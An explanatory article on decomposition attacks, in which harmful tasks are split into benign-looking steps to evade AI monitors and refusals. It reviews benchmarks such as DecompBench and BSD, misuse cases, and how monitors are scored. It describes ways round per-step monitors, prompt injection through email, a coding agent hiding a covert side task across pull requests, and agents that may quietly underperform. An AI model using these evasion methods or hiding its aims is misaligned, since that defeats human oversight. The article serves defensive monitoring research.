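# Testing AI monitors against harm split into harmless-looking steps

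## Why can a monitor that judges one step at a time miss a harmful task?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads the record of the conversation so far and either writes an answer or calls a tool, such as a search engine, a file store or an email account. The surrounding software adds the tool's output to the record, and the loop starts again. A *step* is a single request, message or tool call. A *trace* is the full ordered record of messages and tool calls in one run. A *session* is one conversation, and when it ends the software clears the model's context.

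Companies that offer agents usually rely on two safeguards against harmful use. The first is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this layer brittle because researchers have found many ways to get harmful content out of trained models. The second safeguard is a *monitor*, a separate system that reads the agent's traffic and can flag or block it. Some monitors are ordinary language models prompted to rate how suspicious the traffic looks. Others are *guard models*, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

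Monitors differ in how much of the traffic they receive. A *per-step monitor* judges each step without seeing the others. A *whole-history monitor* reads the whole trace up to the current step, and a *stateful monitor* keeps selected evidence about a user from one session to the next. The per-step monitor needs the least compute because it reads each message once. A whole-history monitor that gives a verdict after every message rereads all the earlier ones each time, so on a trace of 40 messages of equal length it reads the equivalent of 820 messages.

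The saving has a price. Someone who wants a harmful task done can divide it into steps none of which is harmful alone, a practice known as *decomposition*. An invented office case shows the idea. A company's agent has access to the shared drive and to email, and over an afternoon an employee makes five requests:

1. Find the latest version of a certain planning document.
2. Put a copy in a project folder.
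3. Convert the copy to PDF.
4. Give an outside contractor access to the project folder.
5. Write to the contractor that the folder is ready.

Requests like these are routine in offices. In this case the document is confidential and the contractor has no right to see it, so the five requests together leak it. The first request identifies the document and the fourth identifies the contractor, but no request mentions both. If a monitor is given only the fourth request, all it has to judge is a contractor getting access to a project folder, which is normal.

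### The formal definition

Pramod and his co-authors, at the University of Oxford, put this into symbols. Let *h* be a harmful intent, here "an outsider obtains the confidential document". The user splits *h* into a sequence of *k* requests, q₁ to qₖ. The sequence is a decomposition attack if

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The logic symbol ⊨ here means "realises", so the requests together realise the harmful intent, but no single request does. In the office case, *k* is five. The opposite case is *direct harm*, in which at least one message realises a harmful intent by itself. A monitor needs no context to catch direct harm, and Pramod and colleagues trace the single-prompt guard models to that setting.

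The second condition rules out a request that accomplishes *h* alone, but not one that does some smaller harm on the way. Pramod and colleagues observe that an agent working through a decomposition typically commits these lesser harms, such as improperly accessing credentials, several requests before the one that completes the plan. A per-step monitor may well catch them. Builders of purpose-made benchmarks therefore add a separate requirement that each step look harmless, as Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) do in *Hidden in Plain Sight*.

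A second pair of expressions in the Oxford paper describes what the attacker hopes to achieve against the monitor. Write mₜ for the message at position *t* and τₜ₋₁ for the trace before it. The attacker wants

P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0, while P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) → 1.

A reader who sees only the current message would see almost no chance of harmful intent, but would be nearly certain of it after also reading the earlier messages.

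A decomposition close to this ideal defeats any judge that sees one request at a time. Suppose that staff at a large firm ask 10,000 times a month for a contractor to get access to a project folder, in much the same words, and that one of those requests is part of a leak. The per-step monitor receives the same input in all 10,000 cases and has no basis for treating one differently. Its designers can make it flag such requests, which raises 9,999 false alarms, or let them through and miss the leak. A stronger model would do no better, because its input would still lack the fact that separates the leak from the ordinary requests.

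Honest and dishonest job applicants can ask a language model for the same help. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in which people who sought remote jobs under false identities used language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as genuine applicants do. To detect the fraud, the model's provider had to reason over sequences of requests from many users.

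Few real decompositions are perfect, though. The wording of a request can reveal its purpose, or a step can involve an odd recipient or an unusual file. The formal argument covers only perfect decompositions, so how often a per-step monitor fails in practice has to be measured.

When a monitor can see the earlier steps, the harm is still not obvious at first. After the second office request, even an ideal monitor has seen only file handling. The evidence accumulates, and the leak becomes visible when the agent is about to share the folder with the outsider. Pramod and colleagues therefore also score *when* a monitor raises its flag. They compare that timing with a *harm window*, which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.

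A monitor that reads one whole session at a time can also miss the harmful task if the employee makes each of the five requests in a fresh session, because it still judges each request alone. Pramod and colleagues point out a similar problem in systems where a lead agent hands out work to several sub-agents. The sub-agents' traces can together realise *h* even if no single trace does. They suggest watching the lead agent's own trace, which contains every request it sent out.

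Unlike a per-step monitor, an agent trained to refuse harmful requests has the session's earlier requests in its context, so in principle it could notice where they lead and decline. If the requests arrive in separate sessions, the agent has as little information as the monitor.

### Three sources of the harmful aim

So far the harmful aim has come from the user, but it can also come from material the agent reads or from the agent itself. The same office leak can start in any of these ways.

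When the user is the source of the harm, each of the user's requests contains only a little of the evidence. This is misuse in the ordinary sense, and it fits the formal definition above.

In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, an honest employee asks for a summary of the unread mail, one of the emails contains an instruction to send the planning document to an outside address, and the agent follows it as though the employee had written it. A monitor that reads only the employee's requests will find nothing wrong, however many it reads, because the harmful instruction isn't in them. The instruction typically arrives whole in a single tool output, so detecting it depends on whether the monitor reads that part of the trace, while detecting a decomposition depends on how much of the trace the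 monitor reads.

In the remaining case, neither the user nor an outsider wants the leak, but the agent can still split the harmful task into steps. A manager tells the agent to get a contractor started as quickly as possible, and the agent opens a folder that contains the confidential document because that is the fastest way to finish the job. In more worrying versions, the agent pursues an aim of its own and hides it. Researchers in *AI control*, a field that treats the agent itself as a possible adversary, design monitors for this situation. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which a coding agent spread a covert side task over several pull requests, which are bundles of code changes submitted for review.

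Industry and government make similar distinctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups attacks on agents with accidental harm from misaligned agents in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), and separates both from malicious actors' use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) separates adversarial attacks, including prompt injection, from the risk that an uncompromised model pursues misaligned objectives. NIST, the US standards institute, says the second risk exists "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

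The distinction affects what a monitor should watch. A monitor that looks for malicious requests has something to find when the user is the source of the danger, much less when the instruction sits in an email, and possibly nothing when the agent is the source. But in all three versions of the office story, the agent leaks the document by sharing or sending it. Pramod and colleagues conclude that a monitor should judge what the agent does, wherever the danger began.

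### Cases outside the laboratory

Attackers already divide their work in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that targeted roughly thirty organisations and breached a handful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers' software divided the operation into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents, "each of which appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to winning the model's cooperation, so the splitting was not the only reason the model cooperated. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

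Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds several cases from between December 2025 and August 2026. An Iranian actor building surveillance tools split the projects into web-development requests that were each benign. Claude refused nine out of ten of this actor's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently when the actor later split the work into smaller sessions. A weapons-engineering group in Yemen split its work so that no single session revealed the full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests and let others through. A Russian buyer evading trade controls sought goods for government and defence customers. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request, for a price quotation or a list of suppliers, seemed mundane.

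In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs that criminals and other actors left on machines running AI coding tools. Talos found that splitting risky actions across sessions and files was an effective way around the models' protections. Attackers also used other methods, and one of the most common was simply claiming to own the targeted equipment. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, cites an attack toolkit that divided the work among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the full objective.

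These accounts show that attackers have split harmful tasks into harmless-looking steps on more than one company's models. They are poor evidence of how common this is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which it says are not typical misuse, and a provider can describe only the operations it has found. The attackers also used false identities and other pretexts, so the cases don't show how much the splitting contributed. Researchers need controlled tests to isolate its effect, and common measures to compare monitors in those tests.

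### How to score a monitor

Suppose researchers run a monitor over 1,000 traces, 100 harmful and 900 benign. The monitor flags 80 of the harmful traces and 45 of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of benign cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

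*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A monitor that flags everything would have perfect recall but very low precision, so its F1 would also be low.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how many harmful cases the test contains. In the example, one trace in ten is harmful, a far higher share than a company would see among ordinary customers. If the same monitor, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were given a million traces of which one in a thousand was harmful, it would catch 800 of the 1,000 harmful traces and flag 49,950 benign ones. Precision would fall from 64% to about 1.6%, and F1 from 0.71 to about 0.03. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 for this reason.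 They report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, reasoning that a company can stop or review only a small fraction of its benign traffic.

All four measures require the monitor to either flag a case or not. Many monitors first produce a score, for example from 1 to 10, and flag whatever reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. *AUC* ("area under the curve") summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random benign one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The table doesn't give enough information to calculate the AUC of a monitor with graded scores. If the only scores were "flag" and "no flag", the AUC would be 0.875, because the harmful case would score higher in 76% of pairs (0.80 × 0.95) and tie in another 23%.

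A per-step monitor's false-positive rate depends on whether researchers count steps or traces. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a benign 50-step trace is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. This limits how far researchers can lower the threshold for flagging each step to catch more decomposed tasks.

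## How do test builders make sure that each step is harmless and the whole is harmful?

A decomposition benchmark is a collection of test items, each with a harmful task, usually a list of steps that complete it, and a way to check whether the harm occurred. Suppose a researcher turns the office leak into an item. If the fourth request calls the document confidential, a per-step monitor can catch the leak from that request alone, and its score will be too high. If the contractor actually has permission to see the document, a monitor is right to let every request through, but the researcher will record a miss, and the monitor's score will be too low.

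An item can also be too easy or too hard. If a freely available model with no refusal training can do the whole task at once, an attacker has no reason to split it up for a stronger, better guarded model. If no model can complete the task even step by step, researchers can't credit a low attack success rate to the safeguards.

### The construction of DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues built their benchmark, DecompBench, around these problems. They published it in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. Every task in it has to meet four criteria:

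1. The task as a whole is harmful.
2. It needs several steps that depend on one another.
3. Each step is benign when read alone.
4. A weak model without safety training can't complete the whole task.

Requiring steps to depend on one another rules out tasks that are merely large. Someone can split the deletion of fifty audit records into fifty steps, but each step still deletes an audit record. If one step looks something up and a later step uses the result, the harm can lie in the connection between the two.

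Kothamasu and colleagues began with the software that an agent would operate, including the code-hosting system GitLab, the database PostgreSQL and the file-sharing service ownCloud. They catalogued 335 capabilities, which are single operations an agent can perform in that software, such as listing a directory, reading a database entry or sending an email. A capability is neutral, since a payroll clerk and a thief may both read the same database entry. The researchers tagged each capability with one to three roles from a list of ten. The most common roles are discovery, with 91 capabilities, and data access, with 88.

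Kothamasu and colleagues then wrote 101 task graphs by hand. Each node is an abstract step, and an arrow means that the later step needs data from the earlier one. In a graph of the office leak, "find the document" would lead to "put a copy in the folder", which would lead to "share the folder". The role tags determine which capabilities can fill which node. They used these graphs to produce 253 written tasks in eight categories of harm, and a separate stage turned each task into an ordered list of steps. The lists contain 1,522 steps in total, with three to nine steps per task and an average of about six.

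Because the arrows are part of the design, the steps depend on one another from the start. The test runs confirm this dependence. In one run, the agent misread a reply and used the wrong value in later steps. It reported success throughout, but none of the changes the attack required had been made.

Kothamasu and colleagues define the harm by those required changes. Every task has a set of *checkpoints*, yes-or-no conditions on the state of the software after the agent has finished, for example that a certain file now exists on a server. A task counts as a full success only if all its checkpoints pass. There are roughly 1,030 checkpoints, about four per task. Fixed rules decide three quarters of them. For the rest, a language model (GPT-4o) judges qualities that no rule can capture, such as whether a forged document is plausible. One author labelled a sample of 150 model-judged checkpoints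 and agreed with GPT-4o on 91%.

Checkpoints show that a specific event happened, but not that it was harmful. The best evidence of harm is how often safety-trained agents refuse the undivided task. Six of the seven agents tested declined between 88% and 96% of DecompBench's tasks when given them whole. Two of these agents declined only 24% and 29% of 99 malicious tasks from an older benchmark, OpenAgentSafety. Most models therefore recognize the harm in DecompBench's tasks when they see the whole task.

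To check the fourth criterion, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 253 undivided tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with its refusal behaviour removed. The model refused none of the tasks, but it passed only 5.9% of the checkpoints and completed no task, which shows that not refusing isn't enough to complete them.

However, the control is easy to pass. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a larger model whose weights anyone can download, completed 15.7% of the undivided tasks with its ordinary safety training in place, so an attacker could have skipped the splitting for about 40 tasks. The strongest downloadable models of late 2026 are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and Brown and colleagues note that modest extra training can remove such a model's safeguards. A task that is too hard for the weak model in the test may therefore not be too hard for other free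 models, and fewer tasks will be too hard as those models improve.

The mix of tasks also limits what an overall score can mean. Tampering with audits accounts for 24.5% of the tasks and financial crime for 22.1%, so these two categories make up almost half of any average. All the tasks are in English and involve agents that use tools.

### Checking the steps one at a time

Checking whether the steps are benign is harder, because there is no database state to inspect. Kothamasu and colleagues used three guard models that had not been used to write or divide the tasks. They gave each guard one step at a time, without the full task or the surrounding steps. They repeated the check at three temperature settings, which control how random a model's answers are, and each guard's results varied by less than a percentage point. A human annotator also labelled a random sample of 150 steps.

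| Guard model | Steps labelled benign | Steps flagged, of 1,522 | Agreement with the annotator | Tasks with a flagged step, if flags are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 97.3% | about 41 | 142 of 150 | 15% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 97.0% | about 46 | 146 of 150 | 17% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 96.5% | about 53 | 148 of 150 | 19% |

The last column follows from the first. If a guard passes 97% of steps and its flags are independent, the chance that it passes all six steps of a task is 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so about 17% of tasks contain at least one flagged step. Flags are probably not independent, since a task on a delicate subject may get several, and then fewer tasks would be affected. The share can't be much higher than 17%, because Granite Guardian's 46 flags can fall on at most 46 of the 253 tasks, which is 18%.

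The steps in DecompBench are benign on average, but not in every task. A guard that can't recognize the larger plans could still reach a recall of about 17%. That recall is evidence of detection only if the guard flags innocent tasks less often. If it also flags 3% of ordinary office requests, it will flag about 17% of innocent six-step tasks, and its flags won't distinguish harmful tasks from innocent ones. The agents in the study also declined some steps. When given the steps one by one, they declined at least one in 2% to 17% of the tasks.

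The human check is weaker evidence than its high agreement rates make it seem. If the annotator and a guard each called 97% of the steps benign, and their exceptions were unrelated, they would still agree on about 94% of the sample (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03). Llama Guard agreed with the annotator on 95%. The other two guards agreed with the annotator more often, but a typical guard would flag only four or five of the 150 sampled steps. The check supports the claim that most steps look ordinary to a person, but it is too small and relies too much on one person's judgement to settle who is right about the doubtful ones.

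*AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a narrower check of the same kind. Only the first step of each task was checked on its own, and no guard model flagged more than 5% of these steps. The guards received later steps only together with everything before them. The first step is likely to be the most innocent, so the low figure is weak evidence that the later steps also look harmless on their own. Even with the complete list of steps, the best guard flagged only 27% of the tasks. Either the guards are poor at judging long plans or some of the plans aren't recognisably harmful. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the guards, such as DecompBench's checkpoints and the refusals of undivided tasks.

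A test of monitors also needs benign items to measure the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful sequences of requests and 583 benign ones from DecomposedHarm, a 2025 dataset by Chen and colleagues in which people had checked the splits. A monitor that flags every long sequence of file operations would do well on the harmful sequences but produce false positives on the benign ones.

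### Questions that pass three filters

Brown and colleagues took a different approach in their 2025 benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). It consists of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology, whose answers could help someone cause harm. The attacker has a weak model without safeguards and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model breaks each question into smaller ones, sends them to the strong model, and uses the replies to answer the original question.

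What Brown and colleagues want to measure is how much the attacker gains from the strong model, which they call *misuse uplift*:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here T is the set of questions, r_attack is the share that the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model gets right by itself. If the weak model answers 80% correctly, the uplift can't exceed 20 percentage points, however much the strong model helps. If the weak model only guesses among four options, it scores about 25%, and the uplift can reach about 75 points.

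Existing question sets either left too little room for scores to rise or didn't provoke refusals. On HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, most of the models that Brown and colleagues tried scored above 80% on the chemical, biological and cybercrime tasks once a simple trick had overcome their refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and early 2025, refused fewer than 0.1% of the questions in WMDP, a set about knowledge related to weapons, so an attacker had no safeguard to get around.

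Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write harder and more harmful variants of the WMDP questions, and kept only those that passed three filters.

| Stage | Models involved | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions written | GPT-4.1 | 4,800 |
| Willing strong models all give the same answer | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, GPT-4.1 | 4,042 |
| Safety-trained models refuse | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,227 |
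| Weak models answer wrongly in at least four of five runs | Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral-8x22B | 50 |

The strong models' agreement shows that a capable model can answer the question if it doesn't refuse, so a guarded model's failure suggests that its safeguards are the cause. The agreed answer also serves as the answer key, since no human expert wrote one. The difficulty filter was by far the most severe, removing 96% of the questions that reached it. About 1% of the candidates survived overall. An appendix gives a different starting figure, 7,500 candidates over three rounds, which would put the survival rate at 0.7%. Those rounds produced 57 questions, and Brown and colleagues dropped the seven that most resembled others.

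None of these filters applies to the steps. DecompBench has a fixed list of steps for every task, which outsiders can examine before any agent sees it. In BSD, the attacker's model writes the smaller questions during the test, so the experiment also measures how harmless they are. They were only partly harmless. GPT-5 answered 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, far more than either answered of the originals but still less than half. A monitor that fails on BSD has therefore failed on steps that vary in how harmless they look, while a per-step monitor that fails on DecompBench has mostly failed on steps that other guards also classify as benign.

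The 50 surviving questions were selected for a rare combination of properties, so a success rate measured on them doesn't estimate how often splitting works on harmful questions in general. Even if they were a random sample of all such questions, there are so few that a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Their subjects also partly reflect the choices of the researchers, who after the first round listed ten harmful biology topics that were still missing and asked GPT-4.1 for questions on those. The biology results didn't fully carry over to the 15 cybersecurity questions that Brown and colleagues made with the same pipeline. Models refused these much less often when asked directly, and splitting them gave the attacker a smaller gain.

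A strict filter for difficulty is also more likely to keep questions with wrong answer keys than sound ones. If the strong models give the same wrong answer, a weak model that picks the right one will be marked wrong, and the question will look hard. There is good evidence that this didn't ruin BSD. Brown and colleagues tested ten models that rarely refuse and compared their BSD scores with their general strength on biology benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order. For WMDP's biology questions, it was 0.11. If BSD's answer key were largely wrong, the stronger models would not have scored higher so consistently.

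### Circular selection

Whenever a model helps choose the test items, its results on those items partly reflect that choice. The effect can be large. In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 candidate tasks, all harmful. Monitors A and B each flag 400 of them, including 300 that both flag, so each has a recall of 40%. The researcher wants tasks that are hard to detect, so she keeps the 600 that monitor A missed and publishes both monitors' recall on that set. Monitor A's recall is now zero, while monitor B's is 17% because it flags 100 of the 600.

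The selection guarantees that monitor A fails, so its failure can't count as a finding. The selection also lowered monitor B's recall from 40% to 17%, because B tends to flag the same things as A. If B's flags had been unrelated to A's, its recall would have stayed at 40%. A fair test therefore needs monitors that weren't used in the selection, preferably including some from different developers than the ones that were.

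BSD has this problem at both ends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered only 3% and 15% of the final questions when asked directly, but the questions were selected because these models refused them. GPT-5, which had no role in the filtering, correctly answered 1.3%, so the questions also provoke refusals outside the Claude family. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 65% and o3-mini 78%, so many safety-trained models of the time were willing to answer them.

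Qwen2.5-7B served both as a filter for difficulty and as the attacker's weak model in the main experiments. Questions entered the set only if it failed them in at least four runs out of five, so its score is close to guessing because of how the questions were chosen. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family that wasn't used in the filtering, answered 68% of the questions correctly without help, and splitting them up for GPT-5 raised that by only 10 points. Chance makes the selection effect stronger. A weak model that gets a question right half the time will still fail at least four runs out of five in 19% of cases, so some questions enter the set through bad luck, and the model would do better on them in fresh runs.

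Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, deliberately used the same judge to shape the attacks and to test them. A language model reworded each attack session until the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, let it pass or six attempts had failed. The judge caught all 26 attacks before the rewording and 14 afterwards, a drop that the procedure was designed to produce. Azarafrooz acknowledges that the study does not show that the reworded sessions would also get past models from other developers.

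A milder dependence arises when one model has two roles in a test without selecting anything. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, Gemma 4 wrote all the agent's messages and tool outputs, then also served as a monitor. Its own writing might be easier for it to judge than for another model. To address this, Pramod and colleagues ran all their prompted monitors on a second model, Qwen3.6, and three central ones on eight more. DecompBench has a similar overlap, because GPT-4o wrote the tasks and also judges about a quarter of the checkpoints. If GPT-4o is wrong about what makes a forgery convincing, the error could affect both the tasks and the judgments.

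DecompBench avoids circularity in checking individual steps. The three guards checked them only after all the steps were created, and the steps they flagged remain in the benchmark. If Kothamasu and colleagues had removed every step that Llama Guard 4 flagged, it would have labelled 100% of the remaining steps benign, and that figure would have been worthless as evidence about Llama Guard 4.

### Who may use the test items

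Other researchers can repeat a test on their own monitors only if they have the items. But the items are harmful tasks, some with working instructions, and benchmark builders have made different decisions about sharing them.

Brown and colleagues are the most cautious. They decided not to release the BSD questions in full and committed to sharing them "under controlled access only", because the questions could spread harmful information. They had tried to find safer material, but when they started with difficult questions from harmless fields, or with the standard requests used in safety tests, nothing passed the filters for both difficulty and refusal. The questions are therefore dangerous because of the criteria they had to meet. Brown and colleagues do describe their attack methods in the paper, arguing that openness helps defenders more than attackers.

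The descriptions of access to DecompBench don't quite match. The abstract of the October 2026 version calls the dataset publicly available and gives an address on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. An earlier abstract by Kothamasu and colleagues, on the ICML 2026 website, also calls it publicly available but has a placeholder instead of a link. The appendix of the October version describes narrower access, with an anonymous copy for reviewers and, after acceptance, a gated copy on Hugging Face with terms of use and advice on defence and monitoring. These statements are compatible if "public" means that anybody may apply. Kothamasu and colleagues justify the gate by saying that the tasks could teach people how to disguise a harmful aim, and that someone could use them to train agents to do harm. But they also put the dataset under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows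 anyone who has a copy to pass it on with attribution, so the gate does little to control access after the first download.

Pramod and colleagues plan to publish everything, including about 6,200 traces, their labels and the monitors' raw scores. They argue that other researchers had already published all the harmful tasks they started from, and that their traces are no more detailed than those tasks. They add that a simulated environment produced every tool output, so no real system or person was involved. They judge that publishing would help attackers little and would give defenders a shared test. Azarafrooz has released both versions of his dataset under a permissive licence, hoping that others will build larger ones, but he has not released the code that generated it.

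For a benchmark made of old material, the argument that its contents were already published is persuasive. Brown and colleagues can't use that argument, since their questions are new and were chosen because weak models can't answer them. But restricting access to the questions makes it harder for monitor builders to correct for circular selection. They need to test monitors that had no part in the selection, and outsiders can do that only if the people who selected the questions give them access.

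## How often do models refuse a harmful task once it has been split?

Agents that refuse a harmful task when given it as a single request usually comply when it arrives in steps. The fullest evidence comes from DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues gave each of its 253 tasks to seven agents, both as a single request and as a series of steps in order. They cleared the conversation after each step to imitate an attacker who uses a different account for every step. The agent could learn about earlier steps only from what they had changed in the software, such as a new file or an edited database entry.

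The *refusal rate* is the share of tasks that an agent explicitly declines. A split task counts as refused if the agent declines any of its steps. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful tasks that the agent completes. In DecompBench, a task is complete when all of its checkpoints pass.

| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: completed | Split: refused | Split: completed | Split: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
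| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 0% | 16.6% | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 0% | 9.1% | 64.4% | 26.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 25.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 5.7% | 68.3% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 15.7% | 1.8% | 32.0% | 66.1% |

Six of the seven agents refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks given whole but only 5.5% to 16.6% of those that were split. Their success rate rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. Refusals fell in all eight categories of harm, for every agent and in every run. Kothamasu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B three times each and the other four agents once. With 253 tasks, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is far too small to explain these changes.

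The exception is Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model with downloadable weights. It refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when they were not split, so there were few refusals for splitting to prevent. It was also the least capable of the seven models, completing fewer than a third of the split tasks even though it refused almost none of them.

Agents that refuse a task after it has been split may not have recognized the harmful plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most cautious agent on split tasks, refused 16.6% of them, which is about the share of tasks in which a guard model reading single steps would flag at least one step. It may have declined only the few steps that look suspicious by themselves. DecompBench contains no innocent tasks, so it is also unknown how many of those the same agent would refuse.

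### Failures without a refusal

Between 68% and 97% of the split tasks that an agent failed to complete involved no refusal. Kothamasu and colleagues classify these as failures of ability and sort them by cause. The most common cause for four of the seven agents was using a service incorrectly, such as by sending a malformed command. In one run, GPT-5-mini tried to write the required records to a database table but kept getting column names or value formats wrong until it ran out of attempts. Other agents couldn't find the right file or channel, lost a value between steps, or produced an unconvincing forgery. No cause accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures.

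Many of the failed attempts came close to completing the task. Among 198 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini, 57% had their first error in the last third of the steps. The agent passed 87% of all checkpoints, although it fully completed only 68% of the tasks. A partly completed task can still do damage. In the office example, an agent that shares the confidential folder but never tells the contractor that it is ready has missed a checkpoint, even though the contractor already has access to the document.

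Full success is a safer measure than partial scores, however, because a model can pass checkpoints on tasks it refuses. Claude Opus 5 refused all but nine of the whole tasks, yet it passed 13.7% of the checkpoints across the full set. Nine tasks contain only about 4% of the checkpoints, so most of the passes must have come from tasks it refused. Either the agent did some of the work before declining, or some checkpoints can be passed without any harmful action.

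The label "failure of ability" covers every incomplete task without an explicit refusal, so an agent that became suspicious and quietly did a poor job would be grouped with one that mistyped a command. This possibility matters most for the larger models. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 percentage points fewer split tasks than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and additional refusals account for only 8 of those points. GPT-5.6 Sol trailed GPT-5-mini by 20 points, 11 of them from refusals. Kothamasu and colleagues read the traces and blame overthinking, but they don't report how often it occurred.

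Splitting a harmful task seems to make it easier to complete as well as less likely to be refused. A whole task in DecompBench describes only the result the attacker wants, while a list of steps also supplies a plan. Over three runs each, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted about 160 whole tasks but completed none. Qwen3-Coder-30B completed about 21% of the whole tasks it accepted and 33% of the split ones. The rise in success rates therefore reflects both fewer refusals and easier tasks, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

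The weak Llama model without refusals completed none of the whole tasks. Six of the other agents passed more checkpoints than it did, even though they refused about nine tasks in ten. An attacker therefore has a reason to want a capable agent, and splitting the task is a way to get its help despite its safety training.

Kothamasu and colleagues gave the weak model only the whole tasks, though. If it could complete the separate steps, an attacker who already had the list of steps would gain little from a stronger agent. The result for Qwen3-Coder-30B suggests that a small downloadable model can complete some of them. Researchers need to compare the attacker's results with and without the strong agent to find out what it adds.

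### What the strong model adds

The biology questions in BSD allow that comparison. Brown and colleagues measure misuse uplift, the attacker's gain over the weak model working alone. In their main experiments, Qwen2.5-7B is the weak model that splits the questions. For comparison, they also put the original questions to the strong models directly and tried four other attacks, with a limit of twelve calls to the strong model per question.

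The table shows the share of BSD's 50 biology questions answered correctly, using the improved one of two splitting methods. The results cover models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 2025 (the rest).

| Strong model | Asked directly | Questions split | Best of the other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 65.6% | 67.3% |
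| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 82.0% | 88.7% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 81.2% | 86.1% |

With GPT-5, the score rose from 1.3% for direct requests to 50.6%, but only about half of that 49-point difference is uplift. The attacker would get about 25% by guessing among four options, and GPT-5's direct score is below that because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Measured from the chance level, GPT-5's help added about 26 points.

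The gain from GPT-5's answers is smaller when measured against a stricter baseline. When Qwen2.5-7B divided the questions and also answered the smaller ones itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, depending on how many smaller questions it used. GPT-5's answers therefore added roughly 17 to 23 points to what the attacker could achieve by the same procedure without a strong model.

GPT-5's score exceeds chance by more than the 14-point margin of error for 50 questions, so the help is probably real. The sample is too small to rank models that score within a few points of each other, such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues report error margins of about two points, which are too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

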